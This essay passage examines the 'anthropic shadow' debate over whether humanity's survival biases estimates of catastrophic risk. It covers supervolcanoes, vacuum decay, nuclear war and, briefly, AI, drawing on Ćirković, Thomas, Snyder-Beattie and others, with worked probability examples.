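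Five years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) turned the idea into a formula in *Anthropic Shadow*. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Their example is an eruption as large as that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which some scientists think nearly wiped out humanity. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years (P = 0.5) and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

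Each million years then has a 50 per cent chance of no eruption, a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45 per cent chance of one that kills everybody. Only the first two outcomes leave anyone to study the rocks. Survivors have an eruption in their past in 5 out of 55 of those cases, or 1/11, which in symbols is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The true chance of an eruption was 1/2, 5.5 times as high, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is "5.5 times our initial estimate".

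The record understates events more as they become deadlier. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving an eruption, the true chance of an eruption would be about 50 times the frequency that survivors see. If nobody could survive one, anyone alive to check the record would find no eruptions in it, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues therefore write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

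"Anthropic Shadow", a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses its title term for the catastrophes that no one could have observed because they would have left no observers. Whether an event falls in the shadow depends on when it happened as well as how large it was. The asteroid that struck Chicxulub in Mexico about 66 million years ago killed off most of the dinosaurs, but life had time to recover and produce people. Had it struck two million years ago, there would probably be no people now. Survivors should therefore find some very large old craters but no very large recent ones. The paper's plot of known craters by size and age shows this gap. The gap is weak evidence, because impacts on that scale are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none even on a planet with nobody living on it.

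The bias affects fewer hazards than their formula might suggest, as they acknowledge, because it matters only when people estimate a danger mainly from traces on the Earth. Astronomers can work out how likely the Earth is to meet a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, and they now learn more about the threat from asteroids by searching the sky than by counting craters. Supervolcanoes are the best remaining example of a danger we know mostly from traces on the Earth.

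### The dog that did not bark

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas replies that the shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He accepts that, given survival, the recorded frequency suggests a higher true rate. But survival is also evidence that deadly events are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so people can use the recorded frequency without correcting for survival. He thinks people who worry about the shadow have overlooked the second effect.

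The fishing net example doesn't settle the question, because the conclusion it supports depends on where the net came from. If somebody who knew the pond had designed Sarah's net to catch every fish in it, the big holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from only the members that came through a selection. David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He can't conclude anything about the diet from this, because he went looking for people who were still alive. But if he had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, he would have excellent evidence for the diet, even though those centenarians would also necessarily have avoided fatal heart attacks.

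To find out which version the Earth resembles, Thomas begins with a case in which nobody's life is at stake. Jacob flips a coin many times to see whether it is biased. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog, Gemma, barks. She doesn't bark once. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest that there had been few heads. But he has counted the heads. If there were two, the chance of Gemma staying quiet through both is the same whatever the coin's bias, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the bias.

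The same reasoning applies to volcanoes if heads stand for eruptions and barks for fatal eruptions. Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that such corrections apply to anything that passes through a selection, whether or not it is an observer.

### Two eruptions in twenty-two periods

The two effects cancel in this example. Suppose that the geological record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, neither fatal, and that Q is again 0.1. The two hypotheses are that P is 1/11, the frequency in the record, and that P is 1/2, the figure after the 5.5-fold correction.

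| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% | 1/11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 1.9% | 28% | 1/2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.28% | 0.00006% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |

The first row is the chance of surviving one period, 1 − P + PQ, raised to the 22nd power. The chance for one period is about 0.92 if P is 1/11 and 0.55 if P is 1/2. The second row comes from the formula for what survivors see, which gives an eruption in one period out of 101 if P is 1/11 and in one out of 11 if P is 1/2. So if P were 1/2, a typical survivor would find two eruptions in 22 periods, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But there would be only about two chances in a million of having any survivors at all.

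If we ignore survival and treat the eruptions as independent events, the chance of exactly two in 22 is 28 per cent when P is 1/11 and about 0.0055 per cent when P is 1/2. The ratio is about 5,150 to 1, exactly the same as when we account for survival. The chance of living through two eruptions is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, whatever P is, so accounting for survival divides both probabilities by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

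The figure of 5.5 therefore correctly describes what survivors will see if the true chance is 1/2. But people who study rocks know what they have seen and want to infer the true chance, so they also need to account for how probable survival was under each hypothesis. Thomas calls ignoring this a form of base-rate neglect. A patient makes the same mistake if she takes a negative result from a reliable test as proof of health when she already had overwhelming reason to think she was ill.

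He applies the same reasoning to eruptions that no one could survive. Anyone alive to read the record would find it empty, but he thinks they should still be confident that such eruptions are very rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that it hardly ever lands heads. With a uniform prior, this is the calculation Laplace made for the sunrise.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, had already argued that the naive estimate was "probably ok after all", but acknowledged that its author might have missed something, since so many clever people believed in the anthropic shadow.

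### The view from Mars

Gemma's barking has no effect on whether Jacob exists, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented anyone now alive from being born. To test whether this difference matters, Thomas imagines two people living at the same time. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill studies Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have found a dead planet, but she finds a living one with two eruptions in its past. Her existence didn't depend on Earth avoiding a fatal eruption, so she has no reason to worry about the anthropic shadow and should use the recorded frequency of eruptions.

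Jack and Jill can tell each other everything they know, so that they agree on the Earth's history, on how eruptions work and on the fact that both of them exist. The only difference left is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. This could justify different estimates only if being Jack were more probable under some values of P than under others. But given that both of them exist, each could be one of exactly two people, whatever P is, so they learn nothing about volcanoes from finding out which one they are. Jack should therefore make the same estimate as Jill.

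This seems a strong argument that Jack and Jill must agree. It is less clear that Jill can treat eruptions like coin flips, because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Imagine someone who knows everything about the world except who she is in it. If one possible world has 10 people and another has 100, she is ten times as likely to be any particular person in the smaller one. Learning her name should therefore raise her probability for the smaller world. If an eruption would have kept the population small, an eruption would then seem more likely to her than its known chance implies.

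Thomas answers that in ordinary situations people should match their expectations to known chances, and that the odds they give a coin toss should not depend on how someone with no idea who she was would reason. He expects this step to be controversial, and it is part of a wider dispute over whether one's own existence can be evidence of anything.

His conclusion does not always depend on that dispute. A commenter who posts as trammell considered a world that lasts at most two years. The risk that it ends after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely at the outset. On both of the main theories of this kind of evidence, somebody alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 1/2 to 5/14. This is the ordinary update on learning that the world survived its first year, with no adjustment for a shadow.

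### Two estimates of natural risk

Researchers had already tried to estimate natural risks in ways that avoid the anthropic shadow. For most of the cosmic dangers they considered, Tegmark and Bostrom could use evidence from other planets and stars. Nothing has turned the other planets into black holes, for example, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay was harder to assess because it would reach us at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy something else first.

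Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed to estimate how often vacuum decay occurs. If it were common, regions of space would seldom last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using this date and a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that vacuum decay strikes a given region less than once in 2.5 billion years on average, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it does so less than once in 1.1 billion years.

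Thomas thinks that this leaves out the best evidence. The earlier calculation assumed that observers had evolved and used only the further evidence of the Earth's late formation. But our region has lasted for the 13.7 billion years that he takes to have passed since the Big Bang. If vacuum decay came on average once in 4.5 billion years, a region would have only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. At the same level of confidence, he therefore gets a lower limit of 4.5 billion years on the average time between decays, instead of 2.5 billion. The attempt to remove a bias had made vacuum decay look more dangerous than the evidence allows.

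The physicist Adrian Kent raised a separate objection within weeks of their paper. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005), he points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet that formed late is therefore as likely as one that formed early to last the few billion years that observers need, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk from asteroids or most of the other dangers on their list. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would sterilise a region whether or not planets had formed there, and the longer version of their paper uses the formation date mainly for that case.

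Kent also disputed their conclusion about accelerators. Natural collisions are far more frequent than artificial ones, by a factor they put at 1,000 or more. They therefore estimated the yearly risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion and called this reassuringly small. Kent replied that on cautious assumptions the factor might be only ten, and that even a risk of one in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when the loss would include all future generations.

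Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based the other estimate, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they treat any higher rate as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is one in ten, and they think the true risk is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago changes the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

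They worried that a species might need a long time to develop science. Any species able to date its own fossils would then find a long history behind it, however dangerous its world. So they modelled several ways in which humans might have become capable of studying their past, and in most of them the bias was small. Suppose that natural disasters typically wiped out a species after 1,000 years, and that a species usually needed a million years to develop science. The few species that succeeded would have developed it unusually fast, and would typically look back on only about 1,000 years of history. A history of 200,000 years would still be good evidence that the world was not so dangerous. When they assumed that science comes in a single lucky step, the bias weakened their limits by less than a factor of two, even if that step was extremely improbable.

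The bias became severe only if they assumed that science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, such as exactly 200,000 years. Nobody could then have developed science early, so a long past would be no evidence of how great the danger was. They find that assumption implausible because culture develops unevenly. People in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and artwork as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

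Thomas argues that they did not need this defence. Like Tegmark and Bostrom, they had taken the existence of observers for granted, when it is part of the evidence. For us to be here asking the question, humans had to survive for 200,000 years and develop science by then. Given survival, the chance of having developed science depends on how fast people learn, not on the rate of extinction. That chance is therefore the same under every hypothesis about the danger and cancels out when the hypotheses are compared. Thomas gets exactly the limits that they had calculated before they tried to correct for bias, even if science takes a fixed 200,000 years to develop.

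Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with evidence that hardly depends on our survival. Fossils suggest that mammal species go extinct at a rate of no more than about 1.8 per million species each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and species on the human branch of the family tree have a median span of about 620,000 years in the fossil record. The extinction rates implied by these figures are all below the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, as we would expect if our long survival were not unusual. They note that the limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it excludes nuclear weapons and other risks that earlier humans never faced.

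### If every planet shares the danger

Defenders of the shadow knew of the argument from survival before Thomas published his version. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, tries to answer it with an example. Suppose that in any 100 million years, each Earth-like planet has an even chance of a nuclear explosion in its core that leaves the planet whole but remakes its surface and kills everything living there. The Earth's chance of escaping one for 4.5 billion years would then be about 1 in 35 trillion. Turchin accepts that if there were another universe where such explosions were half as common, we would more likely live there, since it would contain about six million times as many living planets. (Turchin gives 500 million, an arithmetical slip.) But if every habitable planet in existence faces at least some baseline level of danger, our survival can't show that our danger is below it.

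This is true, but it does not revive the argument for the shadow. No evidence can persuade people of a possibility they have already ruled out. If Jill knew that the danger could not fall below a certain level, she would not estimate it any lower, and nothing would be hidden from her. Turchin therefore needs a physical reason to believe in the baseline. There may be one for the climate, since in 2020 the earth scientist Toby Tyrrell simulated the histories of many imaginary planets and found that chance helped to determine which of them stayed habitable.

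Even if the record understates deadly events, Turchin expects the Earth to remain habitable for millions of years. He is more worried that some natural disaster is overdue and that people will set it off by accident, like a pin touching an overblown balloon. If pressure builds up over time, a long safe record is little reassurance. Bertrand Russell's chicken had the same problem, because its risk of being killed was not the same each day. This problem would arise even if deadly events left perfect records.

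A more recent paper creates a harder problem for Thomas's claim that survival is evidence of safety, although it mentions neither him nor the shadow. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) ask what people can learn from their own existence about how common life is in the universe. They treat each person's evidence as if it were drawn at random from the evidence of all observers. They find that if the universe has a million habitable planets, our existence is strong evidence only against the hypothesis that each planet's chance of producing observers is far below one in a million. It does little to distinguish between higher chances, because observers would probably have existed somewhere in any case.

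This method can reverse the result for the 22 periods. If a billion planets have the same value of P, about 2,000 of them will survive even if P is 1/2. The existence of survivors is then unsurprising on either hypothesis, and the factor of 79,000 to 1 disappears. If observers appear only in the last period, only the factor of 15 to 1 in favour of 1/2 remains, so the evidence favours the more dangerous hypothesis and the shadow is real.

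That result depends on nobody having been around earlier, but in Thomas's example there are people in every period. If P were 1/2, most of them would live in the first two periods, and very few would live in the 22nd. Allowing for this, the same method favours 1/11 by several hundred to one. As in the study of human extinction, the bias is severe only if observers can't arise early.

It also matters whether all the planets share the same danger. If some have quieter volcanoes than others, most survivors will live on the quiet ones, and survival is again evidence that a planet is safe. The danger from eruptions seems likely to vary in this way, because it depends on a planet's size, age and chemistry. Vacuum decay would be equally common everywhere, because it depends on the laws of physics. But Tegmark and Bostrom designed their limit to hold even if survival were no evidence of safety, and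 it still puts vacuum decay in our region at less than once in 2.5 billion years.

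## What humanity's survival so far is evidence of

Thomas rejects the anthropic shadow partly because he counts survival as evidence of safety. Many people find that suspicious. When someone remarks that the world got through the Cold War, someone else is likely to answer that if it hadn't, neither of them would be here to talk about it. Whether that answer cancels the evidence matters as much for weapons and machines as for volcanoes.

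### Two guns

*Against Anthropic Shadow* tests the answer with an example about two guns. One fires 999 times in every 1,000 pulls of the trigger, and the other fires once in every 1,000. Suppose a kidnapper makes a hostage choose one at random, without knowing which is which, and she points it at herself and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire.

Most people would say that she almost certainly has the safer gun. If 1,000 hostages picked each gun, 999 of those with the safer one would survive and one of those with the other, so the odds are 999 to 1. Others argue that she could never have found herself dead, so finding herself alive is no evidence about which gun she has, and the odds are still even.

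The kidnapper now makes her play again and lets her swap guns. If she plans to keep the same gun, her chance of surviving both shots is about 50 per cent, because it depends almost entirely on picking the safer gun at the start. If she plans to swap, she is sure to face the dangerous gun once, so her chance is about 0.1 per cent. Someone betting on which hostages would survive should therefore bet on those who keep their guns. If the gun she first picked were still equally likely to be either one after she survived the first shot, she would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

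Jonas Moss defended the opposing view in the comments on the post. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which takes in only histories where the viewer is alive. People have the worm's-eye view, so Moss thought they should take their survival as given before estimating anything. Moss compared them to a visitor from outside the universe whose guide keeps drawing worlds until one has a blue sky. The visitor learns nothing from the blue sky, because the guide would never have shown any other colour.

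That comparison works only if someone keeps drawing hostages until one survives. If there is only one hostage and she has the dangerous gun, nobody replaces her.

Moss at first dismissed the gun example, arguing that intuitions about probability are unreliable, but was persuaded by the argument about swapping. Moss conceded that it looks incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning from the past but not when choosing what to do next. The original comment now begins with the note "I don't endorse the arguments of this post anymore!" Moss remained uncomfortable about "pretending we could have observed non-existence", but the hostage can avoid pretending that, because she only has to know how likely she was to be alive now with each gun.

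She could even make the right choice without revising the odds. Before the first shot, she can compare the two plans, see that keeping the gun gives her a far better chance, and stick to that plan. A philosopher might insist that her probabilities never changed, but she would still act exactly as if she had learned from surviving which gun she held, and how to act is what matters to people deciding how to treat a danger.

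Taking survival for granted also leads to odd conclusions about accidents. The Large Hadron Collider broke down nine days after it started up in 2008, and the next year a piece of bread, apparently dropped by a bird, cut the power to part of its cooling system. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, opens with the argument that the collider would have destroyed the world if it had worked, leaving nobody to notice.

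Suppose each attempt to start the collider has a one in ten chance of failing for ordinary reasons, whether or not its collisions would be deadly, and three attempts in a row fail. The chance of three failures was 1 in 1,000 either way, so they are no evidence about what the collisions would do. Someone who takes survival for granted would wrongly treat them as strong evidence that the collider is deadly, reasoning that survivors are certain to see three failures if it is deadly but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing them if it is harmless.

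### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point in *Universes* (1989). He imagines fifty expert marksmen firing at a prisoner and all missing. The prisoner wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they hadn't all missed, but that doesn't explain why they missed, and he ought to suspect that they did it on purpose. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, the chance of fifty accidental misses is 1 in 10^50. Even if the prisoner had thought a plot to save him very unlikely, he should now believe there was one.

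Leslie was interested in fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if certain constants of physics were slightly different. One explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and only the suitable ones are inhabited. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses fine-tuning to argue against the view that existence is certain. On that view, nobody should be surprised to exist, so the constants give no reason to believe in other universes, though many people who think about these questions believe they do.

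In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Scott Alexander raised a similar point about planets. Most planets can't support life, yet nobody thinks it an amazing coincidence that people live on one that can. He wondered why the same reasoning would not make people underestimate the things that could have killed them. The answer depends on whose danger they are estimating. People could not have started out on a frozen planet, so they can infer little about the climate of other planets from the Earth's, though they can still tell that the Earth's is mild. Similarly, our survival is weak evidence of how often civilisations elsewhere survive, but much better evidence of how dangerous our own situation has been, so long as some planets are safer than others.

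Critics could object that the hostage and the prisoner were both alive before anyone pulled a trigger, so they could have predicted that they would probably die. But somebody born in 2000 would never have existed if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had killed everyone, so it may seem that she can't learn anything from humanity's survival of it.

But suppose her grandmother was born in 1940 and has lived through the whole nuclear age. The grandmother is in the prisoner's position and can count her survival as evidence. As with Jack and Jill in Thomas's example, the two women can share everything they know, so they should reach the same estimate. Unlike Jill on Mars, the grandmother could be a real person, because tens of millions of living people are as old as she is.

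### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

Philosophers have proposed general rules for such cases, so that they don't have to rely on intuitions about examples involving guns. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour possible worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them, because a world with more observers offers more chances for them to exist.

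*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* shows how the rules differ. Suppose humanity is equally likely to total a billion or a trillion people, and a woman learns that she is the 45,639,104th. Under the self-sampling assumption, she had a one in a billion chance of being that person in the smaller world and a one in a trillion chance in the larger, so she should favour the smaller world by 1,000 to 1. This is the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than people would otherwise think. Under the self-indication assumption, she starts out favouring the larger world by 1,000 to 1, because it has 1,000 times as many people. Learning her number cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

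Both rules have awkward consequences. The self-sampling assumption leads us to predict an early end for humanity from hardly any information. Brewer and colleagues explain that the self-indication assumption leads to the problem of the "presumptuous philosopher", who strongly prefers any theory on which the universe has a great many observers, before looking at any other evidence.

The post's author had expected the self-sampling assumption to support the anthropic shadow, at least in a universe with only one inhabited world, but changed their mind after working through an example about the Cold War. In the example, a cold war may or may not happen. If it does, the chance that it causes extinction is either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, and these are equally likely at the start. A billion people live before the time when the cold war would happen, and another billion live afterwards if humanity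 survives.

Someone living after a cold war can rule out every world where it never happened and every world where it killed everyone. That leaves 1 per cent of the dangerous worlds that had a cold war and 90 per cent of the safer ones. All the remaining worlds have two billion people, half of them born after the war, so the self-sampling assumption leaves the odds at 90 to 1 for the lower risk. The self-indication assumption starts by giving the higher risk a probability of 43.6 per cent instead of 50, because worlds that end early have fewer people. But once she knows she is living after a cold war, it also gives odds of 90 to 1. Under either assumption, her survival is strong evidence that the danger was low.

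The rules can still disagree if the surviving worlds have different populations. Suppose 99 billion people live after the war in the safer worlds, and still only one billion in the dangerous ones. The woman learns that she is among the first billion born after the war. The odds stay at 90 to 1 under the self-indication assumption but fall to 1.8 to 1 under the self-sampling assumption, because in a safer world she would be an unusually early member of a very large population. This removes nearly all the reassurance, but the reason is the doomsday argument, which lowers anyone's expectations of a long future whether or not there are past disasters that nobody could have survived to observe.

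*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds only one way to make survival uninformative without treating our existence as certain. It requires that a great many planets have life, and that people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Those observers have all survived equally long, so it is no surprise to be a survivor. The first condition may well be true, but the second is hard even to state, because the "same point" could be 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began on it, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to use language.

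People must also choose a reference class of observers to compare themselves with, and this choice causes as much trouble as the choice of a reference class for inventions. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it convinces only people who choose a particular, very broad reference class. He thought scientifically respectable conclusions should not depend much on that choice. *Against Anthropic Shadow* applies his test to the anthropic shadow, which he helped name in 2010, and concludes that the shadow fails because it requires a very narrow class.

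Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not matter, provided the class is large enough for the question. For example, someone who wants to know what share of the British are Welsh can't use a class that contains only herself. Likewise, a class of observers who all live at the same stage of history is too small for a question about how long civilisations last. They support this rule with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory to later work, so the rule doesn't settle the matter. They still think that survivors can learn from surviving. If a woman comes through a worldwide calamity and doesn't know who else is alive, her own survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived too.

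### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

People have had nuclear weapons since 1945. If humanity's annual risk of extinction has been a constant r since then, its chance of surviving these 81 years was (1 − r)⁸¹. We can compare this chance for different values of r to calculate how strongly survival favours one level of risk over another.

| Annual risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 81 years | How strongly survival favours 0.1% over this risk | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years at this rate |
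|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | – | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 2 to 1 | 63% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 | 99% |

Survival is good evidence against an annual extinction risk of 5 per cent. It does much less to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, though that difference matters greatly over a century. Someone who began by thinking the three rates equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 67, 32 and 1 per cent, from the lowest rate to the highest. Their estimate of the risk for the coming year would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, but they would still put the chance of extinction within a century at more than one in four.

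These odds depend on the starting date. The bombs of 1945 could not have killed everyone, and the superpowers took years to build large arsenals. Counting from 1960 lowers the odds against the 5 per cent risk from 59 to 1 to about 28 to 1. The doomsday argument would also lower them. If about 118 billion people have been born so far and births continue at today's rate for as long as humanity lasts, the self-sampling assumption would reduce the original odds to about 35 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

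The assumption of a constant risk is harder to defend, because the danger was surely greater in October 1962 than in the mid-1990s. If the annual risk has varied, 81 years of survival are evidence about the total risk over that period. This record can't show that this year's risk is low, since relations between nuclear powers may have become more dangerous recently.

For nuclear weapons, most of this evidence doesn't depend on humanity's survival. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who would rebuild and remember it, so if such wars were common, most people living now would have one in their past. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* credits this point to Michael Vassar.

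Suppose a nuclear war has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Someone who takes survival entirely for granted can still learn about the risk of nuclear war from the fact that none has happened since 1945. On the model that Ćirković and colleagues used for eruptions, 81 years without a nuclear war favour an annual chance of war of 0.1 per cent over 5 per cent by about 39 to 1. Without taking survival for granted, the figure would be 59 to 1. The dispute over the anthropic shadow therefore makes only a modest difference to the evidence, because on this assumption nine in ten nuclear wars would leave survivors.

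### From old dangers to a new one

The 81 years of survival are evidence about every danger people faced in that time, including asteroids, plagues and whatever risk computers posed, but not about machines that nobody has built yet. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and four years of survival favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 5 per cent by only about 1.2 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because most people who warn of extinction are worried about systems more capable than any that existed in those years.

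The hostage's choice shows why a good record with one danger may not carry over to another. Surviving the first shot gives her excellent evidence that her gun is the safer one, and therefore that the other gun will kill her. This is a reason to keep the gun she has. If she took her survival as evidence that guns in general are safe for her, she might switch guns and be killed.

The hostage knew that one of the two guns was deadly, but nobody knows that about AI, so a new technology need not be like the second gun. If she had drawn her gun from a large box of mixed guns, her survival would be some evidence that the next gun was safe. But that inference assumes the guns are exchangeable, and nuclear weapons and AI probably are not. Unlike AI, nuclear weapons are built to kill, but they can't make plans or copy themselves.

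Thomas does not claim that his defence of the historical record extends this far. He notes that people have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe, unlike asteroid impacts, which have left a long geological record.

### What the anthropic objection adds

Critics sometimes use the anthropic shadow against the argument from failed panics. They rightly say that nobody could ever compile a list of warnings that included a correct prediction of human extinction, and they conclude that the absence of such a prediction proves nothing. That conclusion also requires the claim that survivors can't treat their survival as evidence. Acting on this claim would be disastrous for the hostage, and neither of the two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence supports it in the Cold War example. To keep it, critics would have to adopt a narrow reference class that they would struggle even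 to define.

Proponents of the argument from failed technology panics would lose little if they stopped citing humanity's survival as evidence. The anthropic objection is that nobody would be left to observe an extinction, so survival is weak evidence that the risk was low. This objection applies only to the few warnings that everyone would die, and most warnings on the usual lists of failed panics did not concern extinction.

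Those few cases are weak evidence even at full weight. Suppose all five predictions on Ben Landau-Taylor's main list had been predictions of extinction, and humanity had actually tested each one. Five survivals would favour a 1 per cent chance of ruin per technology over a 10 per cent chance by only 1.6 to 1. Critics can make this point, and can question whether AI belongs on the list, without any theory about what people could have observed had humanity died out.

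Defenders of the argument can fairly cite humanity's survival as evidence against the claim that every powerful invention brings a large risk of ruin. But people who warn about AI can accept that most earlier inventions carried almost no such risk, and surviving them is very little evidence about whether AI is different.
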